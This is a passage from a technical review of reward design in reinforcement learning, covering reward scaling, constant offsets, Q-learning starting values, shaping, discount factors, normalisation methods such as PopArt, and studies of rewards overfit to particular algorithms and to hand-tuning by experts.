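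*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), however, reports that rescaling didn't improve DDPG on HalfCheetah or on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The two results are compatible if the original rewards were already in a workable range, since rescaling would then help little, but multiplying the rewards by a small enough constant could still stop learning. Neither study supports 0.1 as a rule for new tasks.

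In SAC, scale affects more than the speed of learning. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes SAC's bonus for random choices as the temperature times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. With λ for the temperature and H for the entropy, multiplying the rewards by c gives

Σ (c r + λH) = c Σ (r + (λ/c) H).

Scaling the whole objective by a positive constant c doesn't change which policy is best, so multiplying only the rewards by c has the same effect as dividing the temperature by c. In a single choice between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0, the policy that maximises reward plus the entropy bonus chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the action's reward and λ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.2, it picks the better action 99.3% of the time. If the designer divides both rewards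 by ten, that falls to 62%, and further training won't raise it.

This applies to a fixed temperature, which the first version of SAC used. *SACn* (2025) describes the later version, which sets a lower bound on entropy and adjusts the temperature to meet it. As Murphy explains, the designer chooses a target entropy. The algorithm raises the temperature when the policy is more predictable than the target and lowers it when the policy is less predictable. If rewards grow tenfold, the temperature can grow tenfold too and cancel the change.

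The target entropy can also be wrong. The usual rule sets it to minus the number of action dimensions, which is −1 for a single motor. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) considers an action limited to between −0.005 and 0.005. Even a uniformly random choice from that range has an entropy of ln 0.01, or about −4.6 (the paper gives −2, which is the base-10 logarithm). The policy cannot reach the target, so the temperature rises without limit. Engineers also restrict the adjustment by hand. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trained SAC to steer an underwater vehicle along a pipeline, stopped the temperature from falling below 0.018. With such a floor, small enough rewards produce a policy that is too random, just as they do with a fixed temperature.

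### Constant offsets

Suppose a designer adds a constant b to the reward at every step. Over an episode of T steps, the return grows by

b + γb + γ²b + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b (1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ),

or by bT without discounting. When the agent's behaviour can end an episode early, policies that last longer gain more from a positive b, which is why adding 2 to the grid reward made avoiding the goal optimal. An offset can also leave the best policy alone but put a worse one in the algorithm's way.

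The walking tasks in OpenAI Gym, a collection of benchmark environments, contain such an offset. Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, which run in the MuJoCo physics simulator, reward forward movement and add a survival bonus (5 for Humanoid) on every step until the body falls over. If the fastest policy never falls, it receives the full bonus as well as the most reward for movement, so it is the best policy with or without the bonus.

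Mania, Guy and Recht removed this bonus during training in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*. Their algorithm, augmented random search, randomises the policy's weights rather than its actions. The policy computes each action as a weighted sum of the sensor readings. The algorithm nudges all the weights in a random direction, then runs one episode with that nudge and one with its opposite. After doing this for several directions, it moves the weights towards the nudges that got more reward, in proportion to the difference in reward within each pair.

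Another version of the paper, *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), explains why the bonus was removed. An agent learning to walk has to try movements that make it fall, and the bonus discourages this. A Humanoid that stands still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points, less a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. One that lurches forward and falls after 50 steps gets a bonus of 250 points, and its short advance can't make up the difference. With the bonus, random search found policies that stood still for the whole episode. Mania and colleagues say these are probably local optima, which are policies that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist.

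Mania and colleagues suggest that the bonus for staying upright was probably there to help algorithms with random policies, such as PPO and SAC. Random actions keep the body moving, so the agent can't simply stand still, and the bonus may help it. This is a guess about the benchmark designers' intentions, but it would explain how a reward tuned for one family of algorithms came to hinder another. When Mania and colleagues restored the bonus for evaluation, their policies averaged more than 11,500 on Humanoid, the highest score they had found in the literature. At most 5,000 of that came from the bonus.

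The bonus also made results hard to interpret. Earlier papers had counted the episodes an algorithm needed to reach a fixed score on Humanoid, and one set that score at 2,500. An agent can score nearly twice that without walking, so Mania and colleagues used 6,000 instead.

Discounting reduces the incentive to avoid falling. Random search adds up rewards without discounting, so an agent that falls after 50 steps loses 4,750 points of bonus. For an algorithm with γ = 0.99, the discounted bonus is about 500 for a full episode and 197 for 50 steps, so the same fall loses about 300.

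An offset can also slow learning when all episodes have the same length. If two actions have returns of 1,001 and 1,000, an update weighted by the raw return pushes hard towards whichever action the agent took, and the useful difference of 1 is tiny by comparison. According to a footnote in *Exploration in Action Space* (2020), the size of such gradient estimates grows in proportion to the current policy's score, at least in the simple control problem it analyses. A2C and PPO subtract the critic's prediction, which removes most of the offset once the critic has learned it. But with b = 5 and γ = 0.99, a critic whose outputs start near zero must first learn to predict about 500.

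### Starting values and exploration

Tabular Q-learning has no critic of this kind, but it is also sensitive to offsets, because it compares its value estimates for actions it has tried with the starting values of those it hasn't.

Imagine a corridor of three squares with a wall on the left and the goal just beyond the third square. The agent starts at the wall and can move left or right. One reward function gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the other gives −1 for every step. With γ = 0.95, an agent that reaches the goal in T steps gets a return of

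- 0.95ᵀ⁻¹ from the goal reward;
- −(1 − 0.95ᵀ)/0.05 = −20 + 19 × 0.95ᵀ⁻¹ from the step penalty.

The second return is always 19 times the first, minus 20, so the two reward functions rank every policy identically.

Q-learning still behaves differently with each reward. Suppose all entries start at zero, the learning rate is 1, and the agent always takes the action with the highest entry, breaking ties at random. With the goal reward, every update before the first success replaces zero with zero, so the agent wanders at random. It takes 12 steps on average to reach the goal, with no upper limit. With the step penalty, each move lowers the entry for the action just taken, so the agent soon tries the other one. Enumerating all possible sequences for the first episode gives an average of about 7 steps and a maximum of 12.

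The whole difference comes from the starting values. Since the step-penalty return is 19 times the goal-reward return minus 20, the entries in the two tables are related in the same way. A zero in the step-penalty table corresponds to 20/19, or about 1.05, in the goal-reward table. If the goal-reward learner started with 20/19 in every entry, it would make the same choices as the step-penalty learner. This starting value is optimistic, because no real return exceeds 1. Each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it tries the others.

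In larger problems, starting from zero with the goal reward can slow learning far more. Koenig and Simmons analysed this slowdown in 1993 for tasks without randomness, and *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) summarises their result. The time to learn good behaviour can grow exponentially with the number of states under the goal reward, whereas learning with the step penalty takes at most on the order of |A||S|² steps, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states.

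A random walk along a corridor of n squares takes n(n + 1) steps on average, which is not exponential in n. If a wrong move sent the agent back to the start, it would have to guess right n times in a row, which takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps on average. That is 14 steps for three squares, 2,046 for ten and about two million for twenty, where |A||S|² is only 800.

The step penalty also separates good actions from bad ones more clearly. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* compares action gaps, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. In one example with a discount factor of 0.95, the gap is about 0.0024 for the goal reward and 0.0485 for the step penalty. A table can store either difference exactly, but a neural network's estimates contain errors, and an error larger than the gap can make the wrong action appear best. Multiplying the goal reward by 20 would widen its gap just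 as much but would not help exploration, because the agent would still receive zero until it first reached the goal.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note dating from 2003, proved that potential-based shaping is itself a change of starting values. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out the comparison. One learner receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of r. The other receives only r, but has Φ(s) added to every starting entry for state s. After each step, the two move their entries in proportion to these errors:

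- with shaping, r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a);
- with changed starting values, r + γ maxᵦ [Q(s′, b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, so it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Given the same experience, the learners therefore make the same updates at every step. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) notes that they also choose the same actions if their choices depend only on the differences between entries.

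Even an ideal shaping potential can be of little use if the agent's value estimates start at the wrong level. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested such a potential, the true optimal value of each state, on a 25 × 25 grid. With this potential, the correct value of the best action in every state is zero and that of every worse action is negative. If the agent's estimates also start at zero, an untried action looks as good as the best one, so the agent keeps trying alternatives. If they start slightly below zero, the estimate for the best action rises above the rest the first time the agent takes it, which ends the search in that state. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites later work with the similar conclusion that, for agents that take the highest-valued action apart from occasional random ones,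 learning speed depends on how optimistic the starting values are relative to the potential.

Setting a neural network's outputs state by state is harder than setting the entries in a table, so shaping is still a practical way to give deep algorithms such hints. Exploration doesn't explain every failure with sparse rewards. *The problem with DDPG* (2019) gave the HalfCheetah agent a reward of 2 when its speed exceeded 2 and nothing otherwise. DDPG found the reward, but did worse than a variant that differed only in how it updated the actor. DDPG's actor shifts its action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, but a reward that jumps from 0 to 2 can leave that estimate flat almost everywhere.

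*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) also separated finding a reward from learning to obtain it reliably. The test environment was DeepSea, a grid in which the agent must make a long sequence of correct moves to reach the reward. At a depth of 12, A2C found the reward in all 15 runs, and its final success rate was 89%. At a depth of 14, it still found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its typical final success rate was zero.

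### The discount factor

A bonus of 100 for completing a task is worth 37 from 100 steps away when the discount factor γ is 0.99, but only 0.6 when γ is 0.95. With the lower value, a designer who wants the agent to start in the right direction has to add intermediate rewards.

For the underwater vehicle, engineers adjusted γ to fit the reward, which included a bonus for completing the route. They lowered SAC's discount factor from the default of 0.99 to 0.95 to shorten the planning horizon relative to that bonus. The reward function stayed the same, but the bonus now had much less influence on most of the route.

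A short horizon can help an agent learn. According to Hessel and colleagues, optimising a discounted return often gives a better undiscounted return because the agent has a simpler problem to learn. On their nine-state chain, A2C did best with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.9 and worse outside that range. Each move to the right earned an immediate reward, so even a short-sighted agent had a reason to move in the correct direction.

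When the dense part of a reward points away from the goal, a short horizon can stop the agent from pursuing the goal. Suppose a robot is ten moves from a charging point worth 10, each move carries an energy penalty of 0.5, and standing still carries none. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the trip has a return of −4.8 + 9.1 = 4.3, so the robot should go. With γ = 0.8, the return is −2.2 + 1.3 = −0.9, so the robot should stay still. Without the energy penalty, it would set out under either discount factor. An engineer who lowers γ to make learning more stable can therefore cause a previously valid reward to favor the wrong behavior.

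Changing γ can also break the guarantee for potential-based shaping, which requires the shaping formula to use the same discount factor as the agent. Suppose the designer writes the shaping reward without discounting, as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the agent then trains with γ = 0.95. This reward equals the safe one plus an extra term:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.95 Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.05 Φ(s′).

In Hungry Thirsty, if the potential is 1 when the agent isn't thirsty, the extra term adds 0.05 to the reward for every step that ends without thirst. This is small compared with the reward for eating, but the agent can collect it by standing at the water.

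Hessel and colleagues had the agent adjust its own discount factor, γ, during training instead of having the designer fix it. The agent based each adjustment on how it affected later undiscounted returns. On the chain, the agent started with γ at 0.95, which had worked badly as a fixed value, and lowered γ until it performed as well as with the best fixed value.

### What normalisation removes

Much of this may be a matter of units, which software can standardise. PopArt, a well-known method, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns. The critic learns a normalised value n(s), and its unnormalised prediction is μ + σn(s). When μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer to keep the unnormalised predictions the same. For instance, if the mean moves from 0 to 10 and the standard deviation from 1 to 5, an output of 2 becomes (2 − 10)/5 = −1.6, which still represents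 a prediction of 2.

PopArt handles large rewards well. With it, A2C learned the nine-state chain across several orders of magnitude of reward scale. Luo also tested A2C on Catch, a simple game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball, with the rewards multiplied by 1,000. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect, A2C scored 0.002 without PopArt and 0.996 with it.

Some evidence suggests that such methods carry over to new tasks. Hessel and colleagues replaced several hand-tuned parts of an Atari agent with adaptive ones, including PopArt and the self-adjusting discount factor. They then ran both agents on 28 control tasks without further tuning, and the adaptive agent did much better. The agents differed in several ways, so PopArt's share of the gain is unclear.

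Random search needs normalisation even with an unaltered reward. As Humanoid policies improve, small changes to their weights make them fall more often, so the scores vary more. Mania and colleagues found that the steps would have become a thousand times larger by iteration 300 if they had not divided each update by the standard deviation of the scores.

Subtracting the mean return also removes the effect of adding a constant to every reward, provided that the constant changes every return by the same amount. Under this assumption, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant leaves normalised returns unchanged. The assumption fails when episodes can end early. For example, a Humanoid might stumble forward for 100 steps in one episode, earning 150 for progress, and stand still for 1,000 steps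 in another, earning nothing. After normalisation, the returns are +1 and −1. A survival bonus of 5 per step changes the raw returns to 650 and 5,000, which normalise to −1 and +1. The updates stay the same size, but the bonus makes them favour standing still.

Normalising individual rewards instead of returns can introduce an offset. If every step until the goal gives a reward of −1, the mean reward is −1, and subtracting it makes every reward zero, so the agent no longer gains anything by reaching the goal sooner. *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay* avoids this by dividing rewards by a measure of their spread without subtracting the mean.

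Normalisation can't help an agent that hasn't yet found a reward, because zero divided by any positive number is still zero. It can also fail when rewards are very small. In Luo's tests on Catch with very small reward multipliers, A2C scored close to zero both with and without PopArt normalisation.

Newer methods work over a wider range of reward scales, but the range is still limited. Luo mainly studied Disco103, an update rule discovered by computer search that carries a memory from one update to the next. On the game Catch, it scored at least 0.8 with rewards multiplied by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory after every update, the range shrank to between 1 and 1,000. On a longer version of the game, the range covered a factor of only 1,000 even with the memory intact.

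*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes SimbaV2, a control agent that scales rewards and limits the size of returns, and tests it with each part removed in turn. Without the limit on returns, the score for balancing a pole on a cart fell from 999 to 694 with a dense reward but didn't fall with a sparse one. Removing reward scaling had no effect on balancing with the dense reward. On the sparse version of a harder task, in which the agent must first swing the pole up, the average score was 848 with scaling and 715 without it, but results varied too much between runs to be sure of the difference. Which part an agent needs thus seems to depend on how the designer wrote the reward.

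The reward's normaliser is another setting to tune. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) trained a language model to write problem-solving programs. Changing one term in the reward's normalisation cut the average pass rate from 98% to 70%, though one of the three training runs was unaffected.

Rescaling also doesn't change how the software marks the end of an episode. Luo ran A2C on ordinary Catch and hid the signal that an episode had ended, though the game still restarted as usual. Without this signal, the critic adds its prediction for the next game to the value of the last move in the current one. A2C's score fell from 0.996 to 0.0007, and supplying an artificial end signal every 29 steps brought it back to 0.992.

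## Measuring whether rewards are overfit to algorithms

A reward that works well with one algorithm and badly with another isn't obviously flawed. It may be exactly right for a designer who will only ever use the first algorithm. Some researchers treated this kind of fit as the aim of reward design well before anyone tried to measure overfitting.

### Rewards made for a particular agent

Singh and colleagues define the best reward function relative to an agent. Take an agent A, a set of candidate rewards and a range of environments in which A should do well. Running A with a candidate reward r in one of the environments produces a history h, the record of everything A did and encountered while it learned. The fitness function F, which is the designer's task metric, gives each history a score. The optimal reward for A is the candidate with the highest expected score:

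r*(A) = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)].

The optimal reward problem is to find the optimal reward for an agent A on a given task. Because the definition of this reward depends on A, two agents can have different optimal rewards for the same task.

Singh and colleagues' search in Hungry Thirsty shows how closely a reward can fit its learner. They scored each of the 3,240 candidates at its own best learning rate and exploration rate, chosen from a coarse grid, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Rewards that were positive when the agent was fed and zero otherwise did very badly. Allowing a penalty for hunger helped, although the penalty adds no information about the task. They attribute this to the Q-learning table starting near zero, so that negative rewards made untried actions look attractive. The best rewards also penalised thirst, but the size of the penalty had to be nearly right. Performance peaked when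 the reward for being hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for being hungry alone. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but they rewarded drinking so heavily that it ate too little.

Sorg and colleagues argue that a special reward helps because it compensates for the agent's limits. In one of their tests, a simulated bird searches a grid of three dead-end corridors for a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has recently searched. With a reward of 1 for each worm, the bird ate about 9 worms per million steps, far fewer than the 6,000 it would have found by moving at random. The best reward Sorg and colleagues found gave much more weight to actions the bird hadn't taken recently than to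 worms, and with it the bird ate about 74,500. An agent that could remember where it had looked ate about 115,000.

In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of moves ahead. With no planning, it moved at random whatever the reward. With eight or more moves, it could always plan a path to the worm, and no other reward beat the plain one. Between these extremes, a reward for novelty helped, sometimes as much as planning two moves further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this pattern is general, and that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward other than the designer's own. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) describe the conventional approach as using one function both to evaluate the agent and to guide it. Devidze fits the guiding reward even more closely to the learner, by having a teacher change it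 as the learner's policy changes.

A reward designed for one agent in one environment may still work elsewhere. Sorg and colleagues tested this with a simulated bird whose internal model of the world was wrong in certain places, using a reward that discouraged it from going to those places. In one environment the bird couldn't tell two dark squares apart, and in the other a fan blew it back. With the plain reward, it ate 0.014 worms per step in the dark environment and 0.034 in the windy one. With the reward tuned for the windy environment, it ate 0.090 in the dark one, as many as with the reward tuned there. With the reward tuned for the dark environment, it ate 0.078 in the windy one, compared with 0.081 with the reward tuned there. They also tested a swinging two-part arm controlled by Q-learning, and roughly the same reward worked best no matter how finely the agent divided up its observations.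 A designer therefore has to measure how well a reward fitted to one agent carries over to others, rather than assume that it won't.

### A definition of overfitting

Booth and colleagues define overfitting by comparing two rewards. Let D be the whole distribution of learning contexts of interest, and D₁ a few contexts drawn from it. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

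E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁] and

E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D].

M is the task metric, and E[M | r, D] is the average score of policies trained with reward r in contexts drawn from D. In words, r₁ beats r₂ in the few contexts but loses to it over the whole range. Booth and colleagues adapted this definition from a textbook one for supervised learning, replacing models with reward functions and data with learning contexts.

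Their own results contain an example. They trained Q-learning agents in Hungry Thirsty at two learning rates, and retested some of the best rewards with 1,000 further training runs each. Two of these rewards kept the agent free of hunger for the following number of steps per 200-step episode, averaged over training. (The figures are the midpoints of the reported intervals, divided by the 2,000 episodes in a run.)

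| Reward | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.25 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 49.0 | 26.9 | 38.0 |
| [−0.1, −0.1, 1.0, 0.05] | 43.7 | 38.3 | 41.0 |

The first reward is better at a learning rate of 0.05 but worse on average, so it is overfit to 0.05. However, this average gives both learning rates equal weight. If more than about 68% of the contexts in D used 0.05, the first reward would have the higher overall score and wouldn't be overfit. Calling a reward overfit therefore requires specifying which contexts count and how much.

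The definition doesn't depend on how the designer arrived at r₁, so even a reward picked at random can be overfit if it happens to suit one algorithm. Booth and colleagues mention a related gap, which is that designers don't sample contexts independently. After trying a reward with one algorithm, a designer will probably change that algorithm's settings next and switch algorithms only later, if at all. The contexts in which a designer tests a reward are therefore more alike than the ones in which other people will use it.

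### Rewards that work in one context and fail in another

For their main experiment, Booth and colleagues gave each of the four numbers in a Hungry Thirsty reward one of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed rewards that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196. By a direct count, their published rule would leave 3,996, so they must have used a different filter. They trained ten Q-learning agents with each reward at discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 and at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25, changing one setting at a time.

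Each neural network agent took 3 to 11 minutes to train, which was too long to test thousands of rewards. Booth and colleagues therefore compared the algorithms on 107 rewards written by participants in their study of experts, all valid at least in the easier layouts. They trained ten agents with each of A2C, DDQN, PPO and Q-learning, for 5,000 episodes per agent.

In every comparison, some rewards did well in one condition and badly in the other. The most striking example was [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], which led to 232,055 steps without hunger over all of training with DDQN and 107 with A2C. That is an average of 46 such steps per episode with DDQN and one every 47 episodes with A2C.

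Since Booth and colleagues chose this reward for its large difference, some of the difference was probably luck. They trained another 30 agents with each algorithm, and the averages moved to about 139,000 and 15,000, or 28 and 3 steps per episode. The gap shrank by nearly half but was still statistically significant, so A2C does perform much worse with this reward, at least with the settings they used.

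The Q-learning results are more reliable, because Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times. But these cases don't all have the same cause. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged 47 steps without hunger per episode at a discount factor of 0.8 and only 6 at 0.99. This reward is higher only on steps when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its chance of becoming thirsty on that step is always the same, so the expected return depends only on when and how often it eats. The optimal policy is therefore the right one at both discount factors, and the agents at 0.99 must be failing to learn it. The starting values are a likely reason. Being hungry forever is worth about −5 at 0.8 and −100 at 0.99. If the table starts at zero and each visit lowers an entry by about 0.05, an agent at 0.99 may still be trying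 bad actions when training ends.

The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5] did well with a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps per episode, but badly with a discount factor of 0.5 and 5 steps per episode. The optimal policy is different at the lower discount factor. The penalty per step is 0.1 when the agent is only hungry, but 0.05 when it is both hungry and thirsty. At a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that stays hungry and thirsty forever has a return of −0.1. Drinking and then walking three steps to the food is worth about −0.14, because the penalty is larger on the way and discounting cuts the value of the first meal to a sixteenth. The optimal policy is therefore never to drink, even in the easiest 4 × 4 layout.

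The definition counts both rewards as overfit if a suitable rival exists, but they need different fixes. The first needs either a smaller penalty or a learner that can handle large negative values. The second is invalid at a discount factor of 0.5, so a better algorithm would only learn more reliably never to drink.

### How far the rankings agree

Extreme cases show that overfitting can happen, but not how common it is. Booth and colleagues therefore ranked all the rewards in each context and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ. This statistic is the share of reward pairs that two contexts rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that two contexts agree on which reward is better about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50%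 by chance.

| Contexts compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Q-learning, discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Q-learning, learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
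| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Booth and colleagues treat values between −0.1 and 0.1 as no correlation and conclude that overfitting is extensive. PPO and A2C agreed most often, on about 62% of pairs, which makes sense because both use a critic to adjust a policy.

Only one of the six comparisons between algorithms, PPO against A2C, was statistically significant. Booth and colleagues count the others as support for their hypothesis that the rankings are unrelated, but a non-significant result can also come from having too little data. With 107 rewards, two unrelated rankings will often give a τ as far from zero as 0.13 by chance. The τ of −0.04 for PPO and DDQN is good evidence against a strong relation, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

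Noise is a more serious problem, because it affects all ten comparisons. Each score is an average of ten runs, and results varied a lot between runs, partly because the positions of food and water change. Random errors in the scores disturb the rankings and push τ towards zero. As a rough guide, if half the variation in each set of scores were random, an ordinary correlation with a true value of 0.5 would be measured as 0.25. One could correct for this by training a second batch of ten agents in the same context and checking how well the two rankings agree. If two batches with identical settings had a τ of only 0.3, then a τ of 0.25 between PPO and A2C would look like close agreement. Booth and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

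A correlation over all the rewards also weights the order of two poor rewards as heavily as the order of the two best, whereas a designer mostly wants to know whether a good reward will stay good with another algorithm. The best of the 107 rewards differed in five of the six comparisons between algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, for which the best reward was the task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1].

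In the Q-learning experiments, a different reward ranked first in each setting after ten runs. Booth and colleagues then compared each winner with the top three rewards from another setting, using 1,000 runs per reward. The winner was significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons. In the other two, it was compared with [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which had ranked first at a discount factor of 0.99. At a discount factor of 0.5, that reward did about as well as the winner, with 50 steps without hunger per episode against 49. At 0.8, it did much better, with 54 against 44.

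One reward thus matched or beat every reward they retested it against at all three discount factors, and the separate winners at 0.8 and 0.5 owed at least part of their success to lucky runs. The reward that did well at all three is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 with 0.05 subtracted, so it favours the same behaviour as the metric and adds only the small penalty for hunger that Singh and colleagues had found useful. However, the comparison of learning rates showed that this reward is overfit to a learning rate of 0.05.

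### What the scores leave out

The definition of overfitting refers to the policy an agent has learned, but the experiments add up the task metric over all of training. This favours rewards that agents learn from quickly. For example, an agent might train for 2,000 episodes on each of two rewards. With the first, it learns nothing for 100 episodes and then averages 50 steps without hunger per episode, for a total of 95,000. With the second, it learns nothing for 1,000 episodes and then averages 55, for a total of 55,000. The second reward produces the better policy but gets a much lower score. Changing the learning rate could reorder many rewards in this way even if they all eventually led to the same behaviour. The total is the right measure for a robot that has to learn on the job, but the final policy matters more for one that trains in a simulator before it starts work.

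Booth and colleagues also ran each algorithm with only one group of settings, such as a learning rate of 0.001 for A2C and 0.005 for PPO. A reward that failed with A2C might have worked with different settings, especially if the only problem was its scale. Singh and colleagues avoided this by finding the best settings for each reward before comparing them. The results of Booth and colleagues therefore apply to algorithms with fixed settings, which is how people often use them, but don't show that a reward is bad for A2C in general.

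All of these results come from one gridworld, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that its rewards can't depend on position, which limits how much a designer can shape them and so overfit them. A robot's reward may have a dozen terms with separate weights, which gives the designer much more to overfit. Overfitting is probably worse there, but these experiments can't confirm that. The survival bonus that seemed to hold back random search on Humanoid is at least one sign of overfitting on a standard benchmark.

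### Thirty experts and one hour

Booth and colleagues also studied whether people overfit rewards they design by hand. They recruited 30 participants from four American research universities: 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. Participants counted as experts if they had studied reinforcement learning methods, used them in research or passed a course that covered them in depth, so some experts may have had little practical experience.

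Each session lasted an hour. Participants worked in a computational notebook, where they chose the four numbers of a Hungry Thirsty reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. During and after each run, they could see plots of the task metric, the return under their own reward, and where the agent had spent its time. Everyone had to train at least three agents and think aloud while an experimenter took notes. Five minutes before the end, they submitted their best combination. They received 40 dollars, and another 10 if their agent was among the ten best. The first 12 participants struggled with the 6 × 6 grid, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 the 4 × 4 grid.

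Participants tried 4.1 rewards on average, and all but two tried more than one. All but one (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric. Participants who used PPO or A2C had little to gain from shaping, since the task metric later turned out to be the best of all 107 rewards for both algorithms.

The transcripts suggest why they did it. Booth and colleagues sorted the participants' remarks into themes and found that people switched between several ways of working. Some relied on folklore, such as the idea that the scale of rewards matters. Half of the participants pointed out a specific error at least once before changing the reward. One noticed, for example, that a heavy penalty for being both hungry and thirsty would also apply while the agent was on its way back to the water. Others guessed, including one who had ranked the situations from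 worst to best and then said of one number, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

Sixteen of the 30 submitted rewards (53%) were invalid in at least one layout. Eight of these came from the 12 people who used the larger grid and the other eight from the 18 who used the smaller one. Most of the invalid rewards failed only in the harder layouts, since 25 of the 30 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners.

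Booth and colleagues found that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had submitted an overfit reward. These participants had each tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, though the study's other figures imply that there should be at least 23 such people. The researchers ignored the participants' own choice of algorithm and trained new agents on all their rewards with DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings, ten runs each. They called a submitted reward overfit if any of the participant's other rewards beat it by 20,000 points with any of the three algorithms.

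This test is easy to fail. Its threshold of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes is only four steps per episode, or 2% of the episode's length. Ten-run averages can be off by much more. The score that fell from 232,055 to about 139,000 on retesting changed by more than four times the threshold, though this was an extreme case. A typical participant had also tried about three other rewards, and each could beat the submitted one with any of three algorithms, so there were about nine chances for another reward to win by luck.

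The test also doesn't check the first half of the definition, that the submitted reward was better in the context where the participant had tuned it. A participant who simply chose badly would count as having overfit. That could easily have happened, because the positions of food and water changed every time someone trained a new agent. On Booth and colleagues' own machine, a full run with standard settings took about three minutes with DDQN and eight and a half with A2C. Participants had time for 17 DDQN runs or six A2C runs in 55 minutes, so most people can't have run each reward more than a few times. Someone who preferred one reward to another may have been comparing an easy layout with a hard one.

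One case that Booth and colleagues single out shows how hard it is to separate the causes. A participant tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The second reward is 100 times [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which isn't very different from the first. Much of the drop in score may have come from the larger scale, and an algorithm that normalises its rewards might have avoided it.

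Booth and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which averages each reward's score over the three algorithms before applying the threshold. By this measure, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit. The test guards better against a single lucky result, but it still doesn't distinguish overfitting from a poor choice of reward. The study is therefore good evidence that people who tune a reward by hand for an hour often end up with a worse one than another they had already tried, but weaker evidence that they had fitted it to their algorithm.

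Trial-and-error reward design is also common outside the laboratory. In the survey of 24 practitioners, 22 (92%) had used it on their most recent reward. Eighteen had judged their rewards by watching the trained agent and 15 by plotting some measure of performance. Only two had scored example trajectories, as Knox and colleagues did to check the driving rewards. When the agent got stuck, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings, so some must have adjusted both, and the two would then have been tuned to each other. Fifteen of the 24 had started from a reward that somebody else had written, so they also inherited any tuning that person had done.

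### Comparing algorithms on a tuned reward

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind describe algorithm design and reward design as separate parts of building an agent. The algorithm should obtain as much reward as possible, and the reward should capture the intended outcome. Benchmarks depend on this separation because researchers use them to compare algorithms by their scores in a fixed environment with a fixed reward. But if someone tuned the reward until one algorithm did well, that algorithm and similar ones have an advantage, and a new algorithm's low score may be weak evidence of its quality.

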